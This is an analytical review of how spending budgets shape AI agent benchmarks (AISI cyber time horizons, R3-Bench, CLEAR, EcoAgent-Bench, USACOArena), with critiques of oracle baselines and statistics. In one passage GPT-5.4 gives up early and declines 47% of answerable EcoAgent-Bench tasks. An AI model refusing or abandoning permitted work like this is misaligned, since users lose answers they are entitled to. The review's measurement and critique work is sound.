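AISI also reports the results as a time horizon, meaning how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's estimated chance of success falls below 80%. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, AISI estimates that the same increase in budget raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

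The budget also changes how quickly the technology appears to advance. AISI had estimated that the horizon for these tasks was doubling every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the lower limit understated their ability more.

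This happens because long tasks take more tokens. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens used in any successful run on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. The software tasks came from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the human time, though with a lot of variation, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's rough examples (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week) rise faster than proportionally, so they are a poor guide to setting a budget.

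One of AISI's longest tests is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An earlier AISI report, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on this attack and on a shorter one against an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the model.

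However, more tokens don't help every model. When McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on The Last Ones, the oldest and the newest both levelled off before 100 million tokens. The researchers suggest that the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the steps. A score at one budget would not show whether a model had levelled off or was still improving.

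### What large budgets cost

Large budgets make testing expensive. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues ran each model ten times on 100 tasks with a limit of 30 million tokens per attempt, so testing one model could take up to 30 billion tokens. Actual use was probably lower, because in half the runs the harness stopped the model at its first correct answer. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that even with a limit of $4 per task, a single run of an earlier software benchmark with over 2,000 tasks could cost more than $8,000, which discourages testers from repeating runs to measure how much results vary. AISI is trying to predict scores at high budgets from cheaper runs.

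A token count can also be a poor guide to cost, because providers price input and output very differently and AISI's totals combine the two. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2 given earlier, 50 million tokens would cost $10 if they were all stored input and $2,000 if they were all output. Readers need the breakdown that Kapoor and colleagues recommend to work out what an attack or a repair would cost.

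Reporting costs in dollars also lets testers compare agents with people. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a given sum buys more progress from people than from agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A test with a single budget can't locate the horizon, because it depends on how both people and agents improve as spending rises.

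### Agents with a wallet

A benchmark can test agents at several budgets and still let them decide how to spend the money. FrontierML, which the company Induction Labs published in October 2026, does both. In each of its 21 tasks, an agent must build a machine-learning system, such as one that generates screenshots. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 481* that the agent gets 12 hours on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor and a budget of $10, $50 or $200. It decides what data and computing power to buy, whether to adapt an existing model or train a new one, and when to test its work.

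EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) gives these results for two models:

| Wallet per task | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45.4 | 25.5 |
| $50 | 52.4 | not given |
| $200 | 58.8 | 29.6 |

Claude's score rose by about 10 points for each tenfold increase in budget, with no sign of levelling off at $200, while Kimi's rose by about 3 points. The gap between them grew from 20 points to 29, much as the gap between newer and older models grew in AISI's tests. On these tasks, Kimi still scored far lower with $200 than Claude did with $10.

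Claude may get more from the same purchase because it has more knowledge of machine learning, so the results don't show that it is better at managing a budget. Each task also has its own budget, so the agent never has to give up one task to pay for another.

### What a curve leaves out

Supporters of paid contests can reply that a tester's curve of success against spending shows how much an agent could gain by spending more, but not whether the agent can decide how much to spend. In AISI's method, the tester makes part of that decision. If the model is told whether its answers are correct, the run ends at the first correct one. If it isn't told, the curve still counts the run as a success once any submission is correct, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

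McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters by counting only the first or last submission in the runs without verdicts. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct answers. Verdicts made repeated attempts more productive on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, further submissions added 25.2 points with verdicts and 9.3 without. A user without an answer key would get less from the extra tokens than the curve with verdicts suggests.

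The low end of a curve is taken from the early part of long runs, so it doesn't show what an agent would do if it were told at the start that its budget was small. A model with 50 million tokens can use the first 2.5 million to explore. With only 2.5 million in total, it might try a quick solution first and succeed more often than the curve predicts. The curve would then overstate the gain from a larger budget.

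A curve measured with the same limit on every task also can't show how well an agent would divide a shared budget. Suppose an agent can solve nine tasks for 1 million tokens each and a tenth for 40 million. With a limit of 5 million per task, it solves nine and leaves most of the 50 million total unused. With the 50 million as a shared budget, it could solve all ten if it stopped early on the easy tasks and recognised that the last was worth 40 million tokens. Researchers can calculate the best division afterwards from runs at several budgets, as they did for R3-Bench, but they have to give the agent a shared budget to see whether it finds that division itself.

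This reply is weaker when the test is meant to measure danger. An attacker doesn't need an agent that manages its own budget well, because the attacker can set a high limit, restart failed runs and keep whatever works. A contest with limited credits could therefore make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5-Codex left about three quarters of its credits unspent in USACOArena, and its score doesn't show what it could have solved if someone had kept it working. A company that leaves an agent alone with a queue of jobs and one account does need it to manage its own budget, since nobody is there to stop each job at the right moment.

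## Is spending a shared budget well a separate skill?

Before giving an agent a shared budget, a company needs to know whether the agent will waste it and whether a generally better model would waste less. Current models waste some of it, though probably less than the published figures suggest. There is much less evidence that spending a shared budget well is a skill separate from general ability.

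Most of the evidence comes from *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which gives a model six problems to solve on a shared budget. It compares the number the model solves with the number it could have solved, judging by its results on each problem alone.

### Six problems on one budget

Wang and colleagues took 300 problems from each of three sources: mathematical olympiads, programming contests and a generator of abstract puzzles. From each set they built 50 contests of six problems: three easy, two medium and one hard. A problem counts as hard if three reference models wrote long answers to it without a limit, so the labels reflect answer length rather than the chance of success. The contestants don't see the labels, and the problems appear in random order.

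Each model takes the contests with and without tools. Without tools, it writes one long response, and the budget counts output tokens. With tools, it works as an agent at a command line, and the budget counts actions that compute something, such as compiling or running a program, but not thinking or writing files. The agent can see how many actions it has left but gets no feedback on whether its answers are correct. In both settings, the budget is 20% or 80% of unlimited use, as described earlier, measured on whole contests.

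To find out what each model could have done, the researchers ran every problem alone, five times at each limit, with limits of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of that same usage in the unlimited contest. The success rates at these limits form the problem's response curve. If a model solved a problem in two of five runs at the 5% limit and four of five at the 10% limit, its expected score was 0.4 points at 5% and 0.8 at 10%.

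The oracle solves the resulting knapsack problem. It gives each of the six problems one of the five limits or nothing, which makes 46,656 possible combinations, and picks the one with the highest expected score that fits the contest budget. The gap ratio is the share of the oracle's score that the model failed to reach:

gap ratio = (oracle score − contest score) / oracle score

For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 2.34 correct answers in the mathematics contests without tools at the 20% budget, while the oracle scored 3.94. The difference is 1.60, so the gap ratio is 1.60/3.94, or 41%.

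Six models, two settings, two budgets and three subjects give 72 such comparisons. The oracle matched or beat the model in all of them and was strictly higher in 71. Averaging each model's six gap ratios in each setting gives the following:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26% | 8% |
| Hy-3 | 32% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39% | 23% |
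| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | 43% | 21% |

Having tools lowered the gap ratio in 27 of 36 matched comparisons, and the larger budget lowered it in 23 of 36.

### How much of the gap is real

The oracle starts with the response curves, which no contestant could have. Even a model that spent its budget as well as possible without them would fall short of the oracle.

Noise widens the gap further. Suppose a model solves some problem 40% of the time, whether its limit is 5%, 10% or 20% of its unlimited use. With five runs at each limit, the three measured success rates will differ by chance, and the highest will average 58%. If the oracle picks that one, the model shows a gap ratio of 31% on this problem even though it misallocated nothing. The effect disappears for problems that a model always or never solves.

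The published oracle scores may be even more generous. Under the method in the paper's appendix, the smallest limit is 5%, so a 20% budget can cover at most four problems and the oracle can score at most 4 points. Yet three of the 18 oracle scores without tools at that budget are higher, and the highest is 4.30. All 24 oracle scores for mathematics and code without tools are also multiples of 0.02, the values that 50 contests would produce if each problem counted as either solved or unsolved. Success rates in fifths should have produced other values too.

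Both oddities would make sense if the oracle counted a problem as solvable whenever any run had succeeded, and used the cost of that run. Wang and colleagues describe it roughly this way elsewhere in the paper. Such an oracle would be very lenient, because a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 93% chance of at least one success in 25 runs.

An equal split of the budget is a more modest yardstick, since it requires no knowledge of the problems. The researchers estimated its result from 25 separate runs of each problem instead of running the models with six equal limits. They counted a problem as solved if any of those runs had succeeded using no more than a sixth of the contest budget. The yardstick is therefore again based on many chances at each problem, while the model had only one.

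At the 80% budget without tools, the equal split beat several models' own choices. Wang and colleagues say this happened for three of the six models in the abstract and introduction, but for four in the results, where they name DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. The appendix has no table of equal-split scores to show which count is correct.

With a reference this favourable, 71 wins out of 72 are not surprising, and the size of the gap is more informative than the number of wins. Without tools, the gap averaged 1.16 correct answers per contest. Some of that is probably a real loss, but the published data don't show how much. The researchers could estimate it by choosing the allocation from some of the runs and scoring it on the others.

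Some of the budgets were also too small to divide. At the 20% budget, GPT-5.5 had 36 tokens for six abstract puzzles, and those tokens had to cover its answers because its reasoning mode was off. It averaged 0.34 correct answers, for a gap ratio of 82%, but no model could allocate six tokens per puzzle well. Models with a separate reasoning stage were less constrained because they wrote their answers in a second stage that the budget didn't cover.

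With tools at the 20% budget, no model could take more than three actions across six mathematics problems or more than two across six puzzles. Claude Opus 4.8 had one action for the mathematics problems and solved 4.46 of the six on average, so most of them needed no action. This was the only comparison in which the oracle did no better than the model.

The programming contests with tools at the 80% budget are a fairer test, since the agents had between 10 and 32 actions and needed them to compile and check their programs. There, five of the models had gap ratios between 11% and 26%, and Hy-3 had 61%. The true losses are probably smaller, because the oracle sets too high a benchmark.

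### Where the points went

Ten people read the records of the contest runs and assigned a cause to each problem that the oracle had chosen but the model had missed. At the 20% budget with tools, the most common cause for four of the six models was that they had spent the budget on other problems. This explained between 42% (GLM-5.2) and 95% (Hy-3) of each model's missed problems. At the 80% budget, the most common cause for four models was stopping after partial progress, which explained 38% to 67%. Under both budgets, Qwen3.7-Max mostly missed problems because it started them too late.

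The first result is partly due to the tiny budgets, since an agent with two actions cannot work on all six problems. The second is more informative because these agents had enough actions left to continue. However, only one person labelled each record, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed on a label.

In one programming contest, DeepSeek-Chat, one of two models in the study besides the six above, used all ten of its actions on one problem and scored nothing. It began with problem C, which was in the easy group. It wrote a program, rewrote it, fixed several compilation errors and ran a sample test with its last action. The program was wrong, and the agent had not tried the other five problems. When given problems separately, it had solved four of those five with two actions each, so eight actions could have earned four points.

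The order of the problems provides evidence that doesn't depend on the oracle. Without tools, every model at both budgets solved the sixth problem in the list less often than the first. At the 20% budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of a model's output, compared with 17% under an even split. The order was random, so the models were largely working down the list instead of choosing among the problems.

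Working through problems in random order loses points on average only if the model could have identified the ones that use little of the budget and done them first. The oracle favoured easy problems for every model at both budgets, so models could have gained points by recognising them.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models did worse on six problems just because the prompt was longer. They showed Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all six problems but asked for only one answer, with a generous budget. The models scored 1.1 percentage points lower on average than when they saw the problem alone. The largest drops were Qwen's on code, at 8.3 points with tools and 6.7 without. Prompt length explains little of the gap for these two models. The test didn't measure the effect of keeping track of six answers in one response, which could also cause mistakes.

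### Rules imposed from outside

If agents divide a budget badly, a harness might divide it for them. Wang and colleagues tried two simple rules on three models at the 20% budget with tools. The coverage rule required an agent to spend one action on every problem before spending a second on any. The second rule kept that requirement and, once all the problems were covered, let the agent check a finished answer only once more unless it changed the answer.

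| Model | Subject | Actions | Agent's own choice | Coverage rule | Coverage and checking limit | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mathematics | 2 | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 5.28 |
| | Code | 7 | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| | Puzzles | 2 | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2 | Mathematics | 3 | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| | Code | 7 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
| | Puzzles | 2 | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
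| Hy-3 | Mathematics | 2 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
| | Code | 8 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| | Puzzles | 2 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

At least one rule beat the agent's own choice in six of the nine rows, including all three for code. With the coverage rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 1.5 more programming problems per contest, which closed about two thirds of the gap to the oracle. These results are the best evidence in the study that models spend badly, because the scores come from real runs on the same budget, so the oracle's biases don't affect them, and the rule uses no information about which problems are easy.

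When DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose how to spend its actions in one of these contests, it used three on each of the first two problems and one on the last, and solved two problems. Under the stricter rule, it used two on the first problem and one on each of the others, and solved four.

In mathematics and the puzzles, the rules helped some models and hurt others. The researchers suggest that coverage works for code because running a program shows an agent how close it is to a solution, while a quick check in the other subjects reveals less. Different budgets may also explain the results. With seven actions for six problems, the coverage rule determines nearly the whole allocation, but with two actions it only stops the agent from using both on the same problem.

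A more elaborate system takes the decision away from the model altogether. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, built CLEAR, which sets a token limit for every question in a batch before the model starts. A small language model reads each question and predicts how many tokens the solution will take. CLEAR assumes that tokens below this threshold are worth nothing, since half a solution earns no credit. Past the threshold, the value rises, peaks and then declines. For a question with threshold τ, the value of t tokens is

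φ(t) = α(t − τ)e^(−β(t − τ)) when t is at least τ, and 0 otherwise

Here α is how fast the value rises at first, and 1/β is how many tokens past the threshold it peaks. If every token has a shadow price λ, CLEAR should choose the t that makes φ(t) − λt as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t = τ + (1/β)[1 − W(λe/α)]

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of the function w·e^w. If a question is worth less than its tokens cost even at this best length, CLEAR gives it nothing. The system then raises or lowers λ until all the limits together match the budget.

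With α = 1, a peak 200 tokens past the threshold, and a price of 0.1 per token, CLEAR gives every question it funds about 156 tokens more than its threshold. A question with a threshold of 300 tokens gets about 456. A question with a threshold above about 559 tokens gets none, because its whole allocation, more than 715 tokens, would cost more than the answer is worth.

Wan and colleagues tested the method on batches of 500 mathematics questions. For a batch with a balanced mix of difficulty, the percentages answered correctly at four average budgets were:

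| Method | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 3.0 | 12.4 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| In proportion to predicted length | 0.6 | 4.6 | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Shortest predicted questions first | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| CLEAR | 14.6 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 22.8 |
| Oracle with true lengths | 19.0 | 21.6 | 23.6 | 26.0 |

Nearly all the gain at the smallest budget comes from abandoning long questions. Taking the shortest questions first, without a value curve, reached 14.2%, and the full method added only 0.4 points. Giving longer questions more tokens without dropping any was worse than an equal split, because almost every question ran out of tokens before the end. At 1,024 tokens and above, CLEAR was only slightly ahead of the equal split.

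These results also suggest that agents could recognise which problems need only short responses. CLEAR's predictor is far smaller than the models in the contests, yet it ranks questions well by response length from their wording alone. At least in mathematics, a model that attempts problems in the order listed is therefore ignoring information it could probably use.

### Whether agents can tell what they will need

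An outside system like CLEAR has to commit to a plan before the work begins. An agent can revise its plan as it goes, but only if it can tell how much more computation a problem will take. Zhao, Qi and Sun (2026) also treat several tasks under one token limit as a knapsack problem. In *Roi-reasoning*, they argue that language models don't inherently know how much computation a task requires.

Lin and colleagues measured this ability on single tasks, with nothing else competing for the budget. They recorded an agent's full run on a task, then showed the same model the run up to a given turn, along with the tokens used so far, and asked it for the least and the most it would still need. The model could also answer that finishing within the budget was impossible. They repeated this for every turn except the last, but only sampled turns from the longest runs.

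Asking afterwards keeps the cost of the estimates out of the cost of the task. It also lets the researchers compare each estimate with what the run really went on to use. For a successful run, an estimate scores

1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / true remaining cost

if the true cost lies between the bounds, and zero if it doesn't or if the range is as wide as the true cost. With 1,000 tokens still to go, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, while a range of 700 to 950 scores nothing.

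The five models were tested on box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), questions that require searching for documents (Search-R1), real software bugs (SWE-bench) and a simulated inventory business (Warehouse). In Warehouse, they forecast money, time and storage space instead of tokens. Their forecast ranges contained the true figure 50% of the time at best (Gemini 3.1 Pro in Warehouse) and 0% at worst (Qwen3-235B in Search-R1).

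In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models also underestimated how much they still needed more often than they overestimated it. This bias would be harmful under a shared budget, because an agent that always expects to finish soon has a reason to continue with its current problem.

The agents were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reports that people and reasoning models both spend longer on harder items, but people tend to give up where models continue.

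Even late alarms can save something. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if the harness ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible". This is where the savings of 28% to 64% in failed runs, mentioned earlier, come from. Depending on the model, the rule would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The results differed greatly between environments:

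| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms, as a share of estimates in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |

Warehouse contributes a lot to the high overall figures. The researchers created its failures by setting targets for cash, time, storage and cost that the recorded run had missed. GPT-5.2, the model with the 64% saving, saved 91% in Warehouse and no more than 31% in any other environment. A target far out of reach may be easier to spot than a program that will never work.

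The savings also exclude the tokens needed to make the estimates. In live use, the model would have to make an estimate at every turn, and those tokens would come out of the same budget. On short tasks such as those in Search-R1, where most models saved almost nothing, the estimates could use more tokens than they save.

### Separate from general ability?

Wang and colleagues compared gap ratios with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one scale. They found no significant relation in any of the 12 combinations of setting, subject and budget, and concluded that their benchmark measures something other evaluations miss.

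This comparison covers only five of the models, so only a perfect match between the two rankings could have reached the usual threshold for significance. The average correlation was −0.29, so more capable models tended to have slightly smaller gaps. For code with tools, the study's best test of allocation, the correlations were −0.80 at the 20% budget and −0.90 at the 80% budget. General ability may therefore predict good spending quite well when agents have a budget worth dividing, but five models are too few to tell.

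A separate skill should also carry over from one kind of test to another. Qwen3.7-Max fits that idea because it had the smallest average gap both with and without tools, but Hy-3 ranked second of six without tools and last with them. With tools, Hy-3 even solved fewer mathematics problems and puzzles at the 80% budget than at 20%, so it may have had trouble managing a long session with several problems. Across all six models, the earlier average gap ratios with and without tools have a rank correlation of only 0.2.

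Lin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about forecasting, and summarise it with a correlation of about 0.35 between budget awareness and task performance. But they give this number for three different pairs of quantities. In the introduction, it is the correlation between task success and how often a model's predicted range contains the true cost. Later it is the correlation between task success and how well the model predicts whether it will finish, and then the correlation between those two kinds of forecast.

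Their published results fit only the last of these, the correlation between the two kinds of forecast, which is 0.33 across the 20 combinations of model and environment. It shows that a model can be good at one kind of forecast and poor at the other, but it doesn't involve task success. The correlation between task success and either kind of forecast is about 0.45. That figure is based on only 15 combinations, because Warehouse has no success rate, so the true value could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8.

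The best solver is not always the best forecaster. In Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks, at 76%, but its ranges contained the true cost 23% of the time, against 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen3-235B, however, solved the fewest tasks in all three environments that have a success rate, and also had the worst ranges in two of them and the second worst in the third.

Training experiments are a more direct test, because they can improve forecasting without teaching a model to solve the task. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban examples labeled with the correct forecasts. Its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, more than the model did before training, so part of the improvement probably came from learning the required format.

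Predicting the amount was harder. After further training with rewards, the model's predicted ranges contained the true cost 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. When the researchers moved trained models between Sokoban and Search-R1, the models kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original task. For these small models, forecasting costs depended mostly on knowledge of a particular task, so a company would have to train them again for each new kind of job.

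## Do agents adjust when the budget or the prices change?

To test whether an agent uses its budget limit to make decisions, researchers have to change the budget or the prices and check whether the agent then buys different things. Staying within the limit is no evidence of this, because an agent that makes two cheap searches on every task will stay within almost any budget and would make the same two searches with ten times the money.

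Current agents react to changes in the budget or prices. They usually spend more when the limit allows it, and they drop optional work when the limit is very tight. They are much worse at choosing what to buy, and showing them their remaining budget solves only part of this problem.

### When the expensive tool is the right choice

Researchers at the software company Atlassian built *EcoAgent-Bench* to catch agents that follow one habit whatever the task. Most of the benchmark's 304 tasks share this price list, in abstract units:

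| Action | Price |
|---|---|
| Look up how a tool works | 4 |
| Find out which tools exist | 8 |
| Search local documents by keyword | 18 |
| Read a document | 22 |
| Search a stored copy of the web | 70 |
| Buy deep research from a second agent that searches repeatedly | 260 |
| Call a human for help | 520 |

In 115 tasks, the researchers moved a necessary fact to a source that only deep research can reach. In 72 others, ordinary search results already contain the answer, so deep research is a waste. In another 107, the agent has all the evidence and must choose between a cheap model and one that costs eight times as much. The last ten rest on a false premise, so the agent should check the evidence and then decline to answer.

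For example, one question, with a budget of 480, is which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. The cheap sources don't contain the answer, Marvel, but deep research finds it for a total of 322. Another question, with a budget of 90, is who introduced a certain 14th-century notation system. A cheap search finds the answer, John Kukuzelis, for 82. An agent that buys deep research gets the same answer but fails because it spends 364, which is over budget.

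A run passes if the answer is correct, the agent has looked at the evidence and the cost is within budget. The researchers sort the tasks into a group of 222 that involve deep research or a choice of model, and a group of 82 that reward saving. They then take the agent's pass rate on whichever group it did worse on. They compared three agents with four simple scripts:

| Policy or agent | Costly group (222) | Saving group (82) | All tasks | Worse group | Average cost |
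|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always buys the costly option (CopilotFirst) | 100% | 12% | 76.3% | 12.2% | 335 |
| Script that always buys the costly option (RetryLoop) | 100% | 0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 441 |
| Script that plans by budget | 50% | 22% | 42.4% | 22.0% | 173 |
| Script that buys only cheap options | 24% | 34% | 26.6% | 23.9% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 7.3% | 207 |
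| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 6.1% | 268 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 97 |

RetryLoop passes every task in the larger group and none in the smaller. The larger group makes up 73% of the benchmark, so a script that never checks whether a purchase is necessary passes 73% of all tasks. Scoring it only on its worse group gives it zero. The scripts read the stored answer as soon as they reach a source that contains it, so their scores are not comparable with the agents' scores.

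The worse-group score still doesn't detect one kind of waste. In 53 of the 222 tasks, the cheap model is good enough, but a script that always buys the expensive one passes because the budget covers it.

Claude Sonnet exceeded the budget on 74% of the 72 tasks with easy answers, and Gemini did so on 99%. The limit of 90 was easy to exceed, since one web search and one document together cost 92. Even the script that buys only cheap options passed just 34% of the saving group. GPT-5.4 spent the least, largely because it gave up early. It declined to answer 47% of the 294 tasks that have an answer, and it never bought deep research in the 115 tasks that require it.

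Four other agents, which worked at a command line, did much better. The best, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, passed 54% of the costly group and 96% of the saving group. But the researchers calculated these agents' costs afterwards from running time and file changes, and no run reached the cap. The scores therefore measure only correct answers, not spending.

### What a larger budget bought

The researchers also define how an ideal agent would value a run that costs C in total:

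value = R − λC for a correct answer within budget, and −λC for a wrong one

Here R is the reward for a correct answer, λ is the weight on cost, and going over budget has a value of minus infinity. Under this formula, an agent should buy deep research if it can afford it and the purchase raises its chance of a correct answer by more than 260λ/R. The budget affects only whether the agent can afford it. Purchases should therefore jump on the 115 tasks that need deep research as soon as the budget covers the full cost of about 322, and stay at zero on the 72 easy tasks.

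GPT-5.4 attempted the 115 tasks at budgets of 202, 370 and 644. It bought deep research in none of them at the lowest budget, in one at the middle budget and in three at the highest. This is a very weak response, but it may reflect a general reluctance to use tools, since the agent didn't make even a cheap search in 64% to 79% of the runs. The researchers tested only GPT-5.4 on these tasks, so it is unclear whether an agent more willing to search would have bought deep research once it could afford it.

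All three agents attempted the 72 easy tasks at three budgets:

| Agent | Average cost at 90 | At 240 | At 480 | Tasks with deep research at 90, 240 and 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 | 0%, 0%, 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 | 1.4%, 1.4%, 19.4% |

Every agent spent more as its budget grew. The number of tasks on which Gemini made needless purchases rose from one to 14 only at the highest budget, the only one that covered the price of 260 for deep research. Gemini seems to have bought deep research based on whether it could afford it, not whether the task required it.

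This spending is wasteful under the researchers' formula, but their pass mark does not penalize it. If passing is the only goal, an agent has no reason to save when the budget is generous, and an extra check might catch a mistake.

The researchers acknowledge several limitations. They ran each task once per budget. A language model graded most of the answers, and when one person regraded 96 of them, they found that the model had wrongly accepted eight and wrongly rejected none. People checked only 45 of the 304 tasks for realism. The two groups also contain different questions from different sources, so a gap between them may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

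The prices are invented, but whether the intended or the wasteful course of action costs more doesn't depend on the exact figures. When the researchers multiplied every price by a random factor between one half and two, the order stayed the same in all 50,000 trials for each type of task.

### USACOArena with other limits and prices

Zhou and colleagues changed the rules of USACOArena one at a time to see how much the results depended on them. They used the February 2025 contest, whose mix of easy and hard problems forces agents to make visible trade-offs. Each altered version had three runs, while the standard row comes from the five runs of the main experiment:

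| Rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-Codex | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (20 million credits) | 13.2 | 12.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Limit of 10 million | 8.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Limit of 40 million | 13.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Free tests | 10.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
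| Expensive tests | 9.7 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Free hints | 12.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Expensive hints | 13.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Flat scoring | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Steep scoring | 19.7 | 16.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The last two rows use different point values, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the other rows. Flat scoring gives every problem the same value, and steep scoring gives 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 points for the four levels of difficulty.

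The rule changes don't explain GPT-5-Codex's results. Its score fell from 12.0 to 4.3 both when the credit limit was halved and when it was doubled, and to 3.7 both when hints were free and when they were expensive. In the main experiment, it used an average of 4.7 million credits per contest, less than half of even the reduced limit. It spent only about 1,100 of those credits on hints, so a change in their price could hardly have lowered its score by eight points.

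The standard runs may have been lucky. GPT-5-Codex is erratic, and three runs scoring 4 points and two scoring 24 would average 12. Zhou and colleagues also ran nine matches between two copies of Gemini, and the scores varied widely even though the agents and rules were identical. A copy that solved its first problem tended to go on to harder ones, while one that started with a problem too hard for it often used much of its budget and then became too cautious.

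Alternatively, something else may have changed between the two sets of runs, such as the harness or the model version a provider served. GLM-4.5 scored below its standard result in all six versions with altered limits or prices, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 scored above theirs in all six. Either explanation would produce this pattern, because all six comparisons use the same standard results. Rerunning the standard rules alongside the altered ones would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

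It is safer to compare the altered versions with one another. Among the six with the usual points, GPT-5-Codex scored between 3.7 and 5.7 and showed no sign of responding to the limit or the prices. The price changes were a weak test because hints and tests use little of the budget at standard prices. Even an expensive test, at 1,000 credits, cost only 1/20,000 of the limit.

Gemini's fall from 13.2 to 8.3 when the limit was halved is more believable, because it used 13.8 million credits per contest on average and a limit of 10 million would often have stopped it. But its score also fell by 2.5 points when tests became free, which can't have made the contest harder, so differences of that size are probably noise.

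Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best agents are "Capability-Limited, not Budget-Limited", because doubling the credit limit didn't raise Gemini's score. That result suggests that more credits alone wouldn't have helped Gemini in this contest. But if the fall at 10 million credits was real, the budget did matter at that level.

A lack of programming ability doesn't explain Gemini's score at that limit either. When Gemini attempted the February problems separately, it solved seven of them, worth 17 points, using 4.9 million credits in total. A limit of 10 million would have covered all seven and left about 5 million for failed attempts, yet Gemini scored 8.3. With 40 million it scored only 13.0, and Zhou and colleagues report that agents often stopped with credits left over. The separate results come from one run per problem, so 17 points is a rough estimate of what Gemini could score.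 If it is about right, Gemini scored low partly because it was poor at choosing problems and knowing when to persist, which the contest was meant to measure.

Steep scoring should have changed the agents' choices more than any price did, because it made a Platinum problem worth far more than all the Bronze, Silver and Gold problems together. A Gold problem was worth 100 points, so solving a single one across three runs would have put a model's average above 33. The highest average was 19.7, so no model solved any Gold or Platinum problems. Gemini must have solved some under the standard rules, because it scored more than the 9 points that the Bronze and Silver problems are worth together. Under steep scoring, it may have responded sensibly by spending its credits on Platinum problems but failed to solve them, or the difference may again be noise. A record of which problems it attempted would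 help distinguish these explanations.

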